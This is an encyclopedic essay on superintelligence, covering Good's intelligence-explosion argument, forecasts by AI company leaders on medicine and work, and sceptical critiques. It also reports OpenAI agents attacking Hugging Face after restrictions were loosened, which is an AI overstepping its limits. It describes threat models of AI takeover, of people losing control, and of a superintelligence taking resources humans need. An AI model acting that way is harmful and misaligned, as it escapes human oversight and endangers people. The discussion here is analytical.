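# Superintelligence and the Future of Human Existence: The Options, the Arguments and the Doubts

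## What superintelligence is and what choice it is said to pose

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word familiar. A superintelligence would outdo the best people at physics, business, persuasion and computer design, so a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Bostrom's definition leaves room for an enhanced human brain, but almost everyone who uses the word means artificial intelligence. Forecasters usually expect superintelligence to come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person.

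Some technologists and philosophers think superintelligence would change the basic conditions of human life, such as ageing, work and control over events. They conclude that whether to build it, and how to live with it, is an existential choice, meaning that humanity's survival, the kind of beings there will be, or both depend on it.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. A system can be misaligned without being malicious. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that people could not expect to survive in the long run under a powerful system that valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow might qualify, even if billions of people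 were alive under it.

### Good's argument

Most of the debate goes back to a three-step argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

1. Suppose people build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. The ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
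3. Each better machine is a better designer in its turn, so the improvements feed on themselves. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

The second step depends on an unstated inference, which Chalmers spells out. If people designed the first machine, it is no better than the best machine they can design. A machine that designs better than people can exceed that limit, and so can design something better than itself.

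Chalmers also restates the whole argument to show opponents what they could deny. His version has three premises: there will be AI at human level, it will lead to AI beyond the cleverest human, and that will lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Each premise assumes that nothing stops the process, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two, and considers these estimates cautious.

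The researcher Ray Solomonoff made a separate argument about speed. Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and AI takes over the designing once it reaches human level. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so speed would become infinite within four years. Chalmers says physics rules that out, but he draws a weaker conclusion, that machines could far surpass human brains before reaching any physical limits, because brains are probably far from those limits. Good assumed that the improvements would keep coming at a useful rate, which critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) dispute.

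Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it proved "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out this condition, and Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops just before it. In a 1959 lecture, Good had already said that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. People began calling this the alignment problem decades later. Yet he opened the 1965 paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, so people who argue for haste can cite him as well as those who argue for caution.

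### From Good to the AI companies

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known name, the Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". AI enthusiasts had been saying for thirty years that such things were thirty years away, so he gave dates and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also saw four routes to superhuman intelligence where Good had seen one: computers might get there alone, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might link themselves so closely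 to computers that they became superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He doubted that any law could block all four, since whoever ignored it would gain too much.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil treated linking humans with computers as the main route to superintelligence. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the idea to a wide public, and his essay *Reinventing humanity* describes a merger of human and machine after which human existence "will be irreversibly altered". Kurzweil was delighted by the prospect, which had made Vinge uneasy.

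Bostrom returned to Good's condition in his 2014 book. He argued that if a superintelligence became much more powerful than people, its goals would determine what happened to them, so getting those goals right has to come first. In the Oxford Martin School's announcement of the book (2014), he calls this "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced", and probably the last one, whether people succeed or fail. The one advantage he sees for people is that they make the first move.

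The forecasts have a mixed record. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before 2000. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 1996 article he later marked obsolete, expected a singularity by 2021. Both dates passed without either happening. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2030, while Chalmers, writing in 2010, said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

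The biggest change is that companies now give superintelligence as their aim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects their statements. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever founded with two partners, announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. Meta set up a laboratory for the purpose. The paper also lists Alibaba, though in the headline it cites, Alibaba's chief executive names AGI as the goal.

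### Two senses of "existential"

People call this choice existential for two reasons, and often run them together.

The first is survival. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts existential catastrophes into four classes: humanity dies out early; it survives but never comes near the limits of what technology allows; it comes near them, but in a dismal and irreparable form; or it comes near them in a good form and then ruins its prospects. "Humanity" here means intelligent life that originated on Earth, not the species *Homo sapiens*. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows why the definition should not be tied too closely to present circumstances. If Earth became uninhabitable but people, or successors like them in the ways that matter, lived equally well on other planets, that should not count as a catastrophe.

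The second reason concerns what sort of beings there will be. An outcome can leave everyone alive and well and still end human life as anyone has known it. Vinge describes the best such case he can imagine, in which humans become their own successors, those who prefer to stay unaltered are treated kindly, and nobody has to die. But he thinks a mind that never grows cannot live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. It therefore has to grow, and it may eventually feel little kinship with the person it once was. Minds in this world could also copy parts of themselves, merge with others, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. Vinge concludes that the result would be profoundly strange, however cleverly and benignly people brought it about.

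Bostrom's *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013) says that people could merge with intelligent machines, or even replace themselves with them, without an existential catastrophe, unless the new beings' lives turned out far worse than human ones. Someone who cares about remaining human would want to know more before agreeing that either outcome is safe.

The opposite case, a permanent ban on advanced AI and related technology, is just as awkward. Every human body and mind would stay as it is, so the second kind of worry would disappear. Yet Bostrom holds that a permanent failure to develop advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe, because he measures the loss by the future it would prevent. His lowest estimate assumes a billion people living on Earth for another billion years. That makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of about a century each, and mature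 technology could make those lives better and far more numerous. His argument depends on the ban being permanent, since one that ended after fifty years would take almost nothing off that total.

### Five options

Proposals for what to do about superintelligence fall into five groups.

| Option | Does superintelligence exist? | Who holds power? | Do people remain biological? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or postpone | No, or not yet | People, through governments able to enforce the decision | Yes |
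| Build soon | Yes, at an early date | Depends on what follows | Depends on what follows |
| Merge | Yes, and some people are part of it | Enhanced people, or joint human–AI minds | Partly, and perhaps in the end not at all |
| Live alongside | Yes, as a separate kind of being | People, AI, or both under common rules | Yes |
| Be succeeded | Yes | AI | Any who remain do, but they may die out |

Building soon and postponing are both choices about timing. Someone who wants superintelligence within five years still has to say what should happen afterwards, and could choose any of the last three rows of the table. Kurzweil wants people to merge with it, others hope to live peacefully beside it, and a few would be content for it to take over. Someone could also want a thirty-year delay followed by a merger, whereas refusing outright to build superintelligence rules out every other option in the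 table.

The boundaries between the other rows are also less precise than they look. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible aftermaths that the physicist Max Tegmark described in *Life 3.0*. In one, humans keep a superintelligence confined and use it to produce wealth and technology. In another, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans much as a zoo keeps animals. Both belong under "live alongside", since superintelligence exists and people are still biological. They differ in who holds power, which is why the table needs that column. Two of the twelve are societies where ordinary humans, cyborgs and uploads (minds copied from brains into computers) live together in peace, so some people can merge with AI while others live alongside it. One scenario, in which people build a single superintelligence solely to prevent a second, fits no row well.

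Chalmers divides the options differently, giving people four possible places in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation and inferiority are both ways of living alongside superintelligence, and he likes neither. Isolation would cut people off from progress elsewhere, while inferiority would make human lives matter less and might be unworkable next to systems that think enormously faster. He prefers integration, though he accepts that people who want to keep up with machines will probably have to give up their biological brains altogether in the long run.

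### Three forecasts of what will happen

Amadori and colleagues sorted experts by what they expect to happen, whereas the table sorts people by what they want. They worked mostly from the experts' public statements and arrived at three groups of views, or "doctrines".

Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first state or company with superintelligence to overpower everyone else. They argue that once AI does most AI research, human researchers will no longer limit the pace of progress, and a lead of a few months that rivals would once have closed will grow instead. The leader would then apply the same systems to weapons, hacking and missile defence until it could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. This assumes that the leader can control the superintelligence it has built.

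Adherents of the extinction doctrine agree about the speed and the power but reject that assumption. They expect people to lose control, either in a sudden takeover or by handing over one decision after another. They think the loss would be final because most goals a superintelligence might have would lead it to take energy and materials that people need to live. Amadori and colleagues admit that the label is a bit too strong, because they also apply it to forecasts in which people survive in permanent subjection.

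The replacement doctrine is the loosest of the three. Its adherents expect AI to take over many or even most human tasks, doing them faster and more cheaply, while states, markets and property remain. People would still take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. Some adherents look forward to cures for diseases and rapid economic growth, and others fear mass unemployment.

A single expert can fit more than one category. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fits all three. He has written about doubling the human lifespan in a world that still has recognisable states. He also hopes that democracies can turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage, and he has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. The scheme works better for sorting claims than people, and Amadori and colleagues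 acknowledge the overlaps. They are also parties to the dispute. Two of the four work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and the paper ends with a call for urgent international coordination.

The doctrines do not match the options in the table one to one. The usual reason for refusing or postponing superintelligence is a forecast of extinction, but a person who believes AI ought to take humanity's place could accept most of the same forecast and welcome it. Belief in dominance pushes governments to build soon, for fear that a rival will get there first. It also makes "people hold power" look like a poor description, since the people might be one government, or a few engineers with a hidden way into the system. For most of the replacement camp, the choice in the table hardly arises, because they expect ordinary politics to continue, with arguments about jobs,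 taxes and forged evidence. No doctrine corresponds to merging. In all three forecasts people may win, lose or fall idle, but they stay the kind of beings they are now, so the second sense of "existential" hardly applies.

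## Why proponents expect it to transform human life

People who expect superintelligence to transform human life mostly rely on one argument. They seldom set it out in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. AI will come to exceed people across nearly all domains.
2. It will then do science and engineering much faster than people can, and far more of it.
3. The limits that shape human life, among them disease, ageing, scarcity and the need to work, are largely technical. They persist because nobody yet knows how to remove them, or how to do it cheaply.
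4. Those limits will therefore fall, or at least recede a long way.

The argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Amodei's 2024 essay on AI's potential benefits, *Machines of Loving Grace*, starts from "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks it would probably help build better AI, but with less effect than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence eventually limit scientific progress.

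The argument also assumes, though this isn't among its three premises, that the AI works for people and that people don't use it to destroy or subjugate one another. Amodei says he is describing a world where everything goes right. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman makes solving the alignment problem the first step. He also says that abundant intelligence and energy could in theory give people anything else, but adds "good governance" in brackets. Someone who expects extinction can therefore accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion.

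### Medicine and ageing

Amodei has in mind an AI that would do a biologist's whole job. It would choose the experiments, have laboratory robots or human staff run them, and invent new ways of measuring things. He thinks many biologists underrate AI because they picture a program that only analyses their data.

He bases his estimate of the speed-up on how past discoveries happened. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes generally. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so a large enough workforce could pursue many at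 once. He concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

He limits his estimate to a tenfold speedup because cells and animals grow at their own pace, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Extra intelligence does little to shorten those delays, though it allows more work to be done in parallel. He is therefore open to a thousand years of progress in a decade, but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in a single year.

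Stories about discoveries that seemingly could have been made sooner, such as CRISPR, are weaker evidence than they seem because they only cover problems that somebody eventually solved. We can infer little from them about problems that clever people have worked on for decades without success, and Alzheimer's disease may be one of them.

Amodei's list of results includes preventing or treating nearly all infectious disease, cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95 percent or more, preventing Alzheimer's, and curing most mental illness. He also expects people to gain control over their weight, appearance and reproduction. The boldest item is doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. After that, he says, medicine might extend lifespans by more than a year every year, so many people alive today could live as long as they want.

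Amodei's first argument for a doubling of human lifespan is that life expectancy already rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling would be "on trend". This is weak support, because life expectancy can rise without adults living any longer. If a third of all babies died at birth and everyone else lived to 60, life expectancy would be 40, and preventing the infant deaths would raise it to 60. Amodei acknowledges that much of the real increase came about in a similar way, but says he is trusting the trend anyway.

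The biological evidence for longer lifespans is better. Some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and some turtles live for 200 years. Turtles show that an animal can live that long, but researchers would still have to work out how a human could. They would also need a reliable measure of how fast a person is ageing, because otherwise each trial would last decades. Amodei admits that people might double the human lifespan within his ten-year timeframe and not yet know it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and said that AI could eventually make death a choice, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026).

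### Production and work

Altman says intelligence and energy have long limited human progress, and he describes how machines could make both abundant. In his scenario, people build the first million humanoid robots by conventional means. Those robots then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. Once data centre production is automated, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity. He estimates that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, which would cost about 0.005 cents at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. The loop resembles Good's, but its speed is limited by how fast mines can produce materials and factories can be built.

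Amodei's "dream scenario" in 2024 was growth of 20 percent a year in developing countries, half of it from better economic decisions and half from new technology. At that rate, an income of $2,000 a head, roughly the figure he gives for sub-Saharan Africa, would reach about $12,400 in ten years, which is close to China's today. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay on the risks, Amodei (2026) recalls the earlier essay as suggesting that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent might be possible, without limiting this to developing countries. That is a bigger claim than he made in 2024. His precedent then was the East Asian economies that grew by about 10 percent a year while catching up with richer countries whose methods they could copy.

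If machines take over production, people will no longer need to work, but they may also lose their wages. Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and is fairly relaxed about it. He says that a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, and that people will find new things to do and to want.

Amodei used to lean further that way than he does now. He describes how mechanisation helped farm workers at first, because when machines did 90 percent of a job, a person could do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent. When machines took over nearly everything, people moved to factories. He would bet "pretty strongly" against this happening again, because AI is a substitute for human labour in general. Someone who leaves an automated job in finance will find that AI is also good at consulting and law, and at whatever new jobs appear. In 2025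 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

Economists often argue from comparative advantage that people can still gain by specialising where they are least behind, even if AI does everything better. In 2024 Amodei expected this to protect workers for some time, but by 2026 he was stressing its limits. If AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even the small cost of dealing with a human could exceed the benefit, and where it doesn't, wages could still be very low.

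Altman and Amodei also differ on whether people will keep preferring other people to machines. Altman thinks humans have a lasting advantage because "we don't care very much about machines". Amodei is less sure. He notes that many people find it easier to discuss their problems with AI than with a therapist. He also says that his sister, who was ill during a pregnancy, found that Anthropic's model Claude had a better bedside manner than her carers.

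### Knowledge

Faster research matters to both Altman and Amodei partly because it speeds up further research. Altman reports that scientists already say they are two or three times more productive with AI, and he thinks advanced AI's most significant use may be in AI research itself. If it could do a decade's worth of that research in a year, or a month, progress in other fields would change too. He calls the present stage "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" because people still direct the work. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human direction.

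The benefits would vary by field. Mathematicians need no laboratory, so better reasoning could lead almost directly to new theorems. Particle physicists, in Amodei's example, already have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, so a superintelligence might help mainly by speeding up construction of a larger accelerator. In chaotic systems, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends forecasts only slightly.

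### The dates, and how they have moved

Kurzweil made the oldest of these predictions in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected human-level AI around 2029 and, as Fortune (2026) puts it, an effective merger of humans and computers around 2045. He kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The 2029 date looked extravagant in 2005, but some heads of AI companies now expect human-level AI sooner.

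Altman's dates have been looser. In a 2024 post that Lockwood quotes in *The Intelligence Age*, he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is in 2030, and three thousand is in late 2032. In *The Gentle Singularity* he predicted systems that find novel insights in 2026, and perhaps useful robots in 2027. The 2026 prediction has come true in mathematics, where AI has solved long-open problems. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, while people still love their families and swim in lakes. By July 2026, Fortune reported, he said he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence, for the first time in more than a decade.

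Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and that the medical advances might then take five to ten years. On this aggressive timetable, everything on his list would happen between about 2031 and 2036. In January 2026 he still thought powerful AI might be one or two years off. That June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) called it likely if the scaling laws (the pattern that AI improves as developers add computing power) held for another year or two. His earliest date has slipped by at least a year.

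Amodei's predicted date for curing major diseases has hardly changed, and he has dropped some of his qualifications. In a video for investors in November 2026, before Anthropic sold shares to the public, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". In 2024 he had expected some rare cancers to persist and existing damage from Alzheimer's to be very difficult to reverse. He had also written that AI companies risk sounding like propagandists when they talk about the benefits of AI. *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026) reports the newer prediction alongside Anthropic's account of its drug research, most of which has not reached human testing.

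Drug developers reacted badly. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said his company had evaluated about 50 AI companies using a database of 10,000 compounds, and that none had independently produced a working drug. *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), called the timetable impossible because a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing. A drug that took seven years could still meet the ten-year timetable, but it would have to enter trials by late 2029.

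In 2024, Amodei had already answered the point about trials by arguing that most are slow because most drugs barely work, and it takes a large study to detect a small benefit. By contrast, regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. That comparison suits some diseases much better than others. In a pandemic, so many people catch the virus that researchers soon see whether a vaccine works. But to learn whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's, they have to watch healthy people for years, however good the drug is.

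He was more careful after the share sale. In remarks reported in Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026), he again spoke of a century of progress in a decade, but said that "all we have are early results" and that trials would still take time.

### *Deep Utopia* and the question of purpose

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book built around a series of imaginary lectures, Bostrom asks what people would live for if they had solved alignment, politics and every practical problem that technology can solve. He does not predict that this will happen.

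He calls the loss of jobs shallow redundancy, the smaller of the two changes he describes. People without paid work would still need to keep fit, study, shop for presents and bring up their children. Deep redundancy would remove the need for people to do these things too. A pill would give the body all the benefits of an hour in the gym, and a machine would choose better presents for your friends than you could. A direct change to the brain could replace years of study, and an artificial carer might look after children better than their parents.

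Amodei's remarks on meaning mostly address the smaller change, in which AI outdoes people but doesn't make their efforts unnecessary. He points out that hardly anyone is the world's best at something, and that few people mind. He can spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster without minding that others are much better. But a pill that provided the same health benefits would remove the reason to cycle for someone who does it to stay healthy, though not for someone who simply likes cycling. In his 2026 essay, he comes closer to Bostrom's worry when he imagines an AI that constantly watches people and tells them what to do and say, giving them a life that is good in most respects but has no freedom or pride of accomplishment.

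Bostrom offers five things that could still make such a life worth living:

- **Pleasure**, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly.
- **The texture of experience**: a mind absorbed in beauty, understanding or love has more than bare contentment.
- **Activity for its own sake**, whatever it produces.
- **Artificial purposes**, which people adopt in order to have something to strive for. A golfer decides that the ball must reach the hole, and that only a club may move it.
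- **Social and cultural ties**, which create tasks that no machine can take over because it matters who does them. Examples are keeping a promise, honouring a dead parent, or making something for a friend who wants it to come from you.

The philosopher Bernard Suits anticipated an objection to the artificial purposes in his story *The Grasshopper* (1978). Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and he argued that in utopia there would be nothing to do but play games. At the end of the book, his hero has a vision of people in utopia who build houses or do science. When they learn that nobody needs the results and that they have only been playing, they conclude that their lives have been worth nothing.

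The technology Bostrom imagines could adjust people's minds so that nobody ever felt bored or useless. But he recognises that a life can be dull or pointless without seeming so to the person living it. The social ties withstand Suits's objection best, because the friend really does want the present to come from you, which gives the effort a point outside the game. It is much harder to say whether ties like that could fill a life of 150 years.

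### The premise that carries the most weight

If AI never surpasses people, this argument fails at the first step, as do most arguments for fearing superintelligence. The third premise is specific to this argument. If it is false, people could have much better science and still have much the same troubles as before.

Some limits on human life are largely technical, but others may not be. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, yet smallpox kept killing people until the 1970s, for most of that time because money, organisation and political will were lacking. Amodei is less confident about what AI can do as the problems become less technical. He is most confident about inventing treatments, and less so about economic growth, where laws, habits and corruption get in the way. He guesses that about half of the health benefits might reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.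 He sees no strong reason to think AI favours peace or democracy.

The premise could also be only partly true within medicine, if AI cures the main diseases but does nothing about ageing. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, a pattern the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. Halving the risk at every age therefore adds only about eight years of life. Cutting the risk from every cause by 95 percent, the figure Amodei gives for cancer alone, would add about 35 years, raising a life expectancy of 80 to about 115. To raise it to 150, Amodei's figure, medicine would have to prevent more than 99.7 percent of deaths at every age. The only plausible way to reach 150 is to slow ageing.

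People in that world would escape most of the illnesses they now fear, but they would still grow old, weaken and die, some decades later than they do today. Amodei expects AI to radically improve the finances of Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for older people, by changing the ratio of workers to pensioners. But if people lived to 115 and still aged as they do now, someone who retired at 67 would draw a pension for almost half a century, and there would be fewer workers for each pensioner.

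## Why sceptics doubt these scenarios

Sceptics disagree with one another almost as much as they disagree with Altman and Amodei. Some accept that AI could match people at most intellectual work, and doubt only that it would then quickly surpass them. Others think the companies are building the wrong kind of system. Even assuming a great deal of progress, two Princeton computer scientists expect society to change over decades. Some critics care less about whether the forecasts are right than about who gains when people believe them.

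### Whether self-improvement would run away

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the next step, in which machine intelligence keeps growing at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds that of humans. Many things grow explosively for a while and then stop. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted it would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites shows it levelling off at around 11 billion.

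Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a simple formula for the growth of AI:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty

Difficulty here means the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. If an AI does its own design work, the effort it can put in grows with its intelligence. If difficulty stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially, which can be quite slow. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that difficulty falls as intelligence rises. In his model, intelligence then doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after eighteen months.

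He bases this assumption on Moore's law, the pattern that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and asks readers to suppose that roughly constant effort produced these doublings. Thorstad points out that the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In drug research, for example, American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars spent in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. AI researchers would also face harder problems once the easy ones were solved.

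Bottlenecks are another problem. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program's work without limit but not the rest, the program will never run more than ten times as fast. Better hardware also requires mines, chip plants and power stations, and the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

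Thorstad also finds little evidence for the opposing view. Chalmers argued that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

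A good reply to Thorstad is that research does get harder, but may not get harder fast enough to stop the acceleration. The eighteenfold rise in effort was spread over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If AI takes over the research, and each doubling of computing power also doubles the amount of research it can do, the next doubling takes 1.14 ÷ 2, or 57 percent, of the time the last one took. If the first doubling takes two years, the infinite series takes about 4.7 years in total, compared with four years in Solomonoff's series, which ignored rising difficulty.

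Diminishing returns at that rate would barely delay an explosion. But if a doubling of computing power made AI only 10 percent better at research, each round would take slightly longer than the last, and there would be no explosion. On these figures, an explosion would occur only if each doubling made AI more than 14 percent better at research. The threshold for software could be quite different.

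This makes the last objection the important one, and the evidence for it is mixed. Chess and Go players measure strength in Elo points, which follow a logarithmic scale. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent.

Amadori and colleagues report the proponents' view that AI could relieve one bottleneck, the shortage of computing power, perhaps by designing better chips and speeding up their production. The factories would still take time to build. However, even a short explosion could matter. One that stopped after a hundredfold improvement would prove Bostrom's curve wrong and might still leave people far behind.

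Thorstad argues that a prediction as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs extraordinary evidence, and that nobody has provided it, though he doesn't say an explosion is impossible. If he is right, the usual argument for expecting extinction is also weaker, because slower growth gives rivals time to compete and everyone else time to react. Anyone who still expects a catastrophe has to explain how an AI without overwhelming powers would cause one.

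### Whether language models can get there

In September 2026, several Anthropic employees said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) replied that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible. Anthropic and OpenAI work mainly on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Newport thinks that making these models bigger won't be nearly enough to reach superintelligence, and that many key innovations are missing. He also says that some of the most impressive AI, such as the systems that predict protein structures or drive cars, has very little to do with language models.

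The companies answer that the models will come up with the missing innovations themselves. Newport calls this a warmed-over version of Good's idea, and says it lets people talk solemnly about science fiction without going into technical details. The answer can become circular, because if language models cannot have fundamentally new ideas, nobody can count on them to invent their own replacement.

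But the companies only need language models that are good enough at research to help find whatever comes next, even if those models never become superintelligent themselves. Newport doesn't say which innovations are missing, so it is hard to judge whether AI could supply them. AI's recent results in mathematics are evidence against the idea that it can only repeat what people have already worked out. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a computer can check a proof, whereas testing a new AI design may take months of training on expensive hardware. The age of Good's idea is weak evidence for or against it, since for most of the past sixty years no AI was good enough to test it.

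Newport still thinks the companies can do harm, because people who believe they are racing to build the most powerful technology ever will care less about the damage they do on the way. His example is from that summer, when OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He says OpenAI had removed restrictions and contained the agents poorly because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and wants outsiders to intervene.

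### Why capable AI might still change society slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which took decades to change the world. This is what they mean by "normal". They expect AI to have profound effects, and their argument doesn't depend on its progress stalling.

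*AI as Normal Technology* divides the process from invention to widespread use into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require changes to firms, laws and habits. Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming in slides of the same title. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product based on them. In the adoption stage, a few people start making simple apps for themselves, and diffusion might eventually make software extremely personalised.

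Different obstacles slow each stage, and a better model removes only some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is safety. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

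In September 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restated their argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that a company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability overnight, but can't make them use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users were using them on any given day. They also said that disappointment with a new model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their view, because they expect the effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

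One slow stage can limit how much AI speeds up a whole process. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six to test. If AI makes discovery 100 times as fast, that stage takes about two weeks and the total falls from 10 years to 6.04, making the whole process only 1.66 times as fast. Instant discovery would save just two more weeks.

Proponents reply that AI could speed up testing too. Amodei argues that better drugs need smaller trials, and AI might also predict which drugs will fail, so nobody wastes years testing them. If testing took two years instead of six, the whole process would take 2.04 years, almost five times as fast as now. For it to be ten times as fast, testing would have to take less than a year, which is very hard when a drug's benefits take years to appear.

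The example also measures only the wait for one drug. If AI found many more good candidates and hospitals could test them at the same time, no new drugs would arrive for six years, but then a great many would. The supply of doctors and volunteers would also limit how many trials could run at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that societies probably won't let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people, and shouldn't. Part of the delay is therefore a choice, and they describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction". A government afraid of falling behind might choose differently.

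### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people who worry about superintelligence should measure power rather than intelligence, which is hard to define and doesn't fit on a single scale. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Human power has grown enormously, mostly through tools rather than biological change, and they see AI as one more tool. They therefore think the fair comparison is between AI and people who also have AI.

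Some sceptics predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. More calculation keeps improving play in chess, but they think good human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone could predict from the available information.

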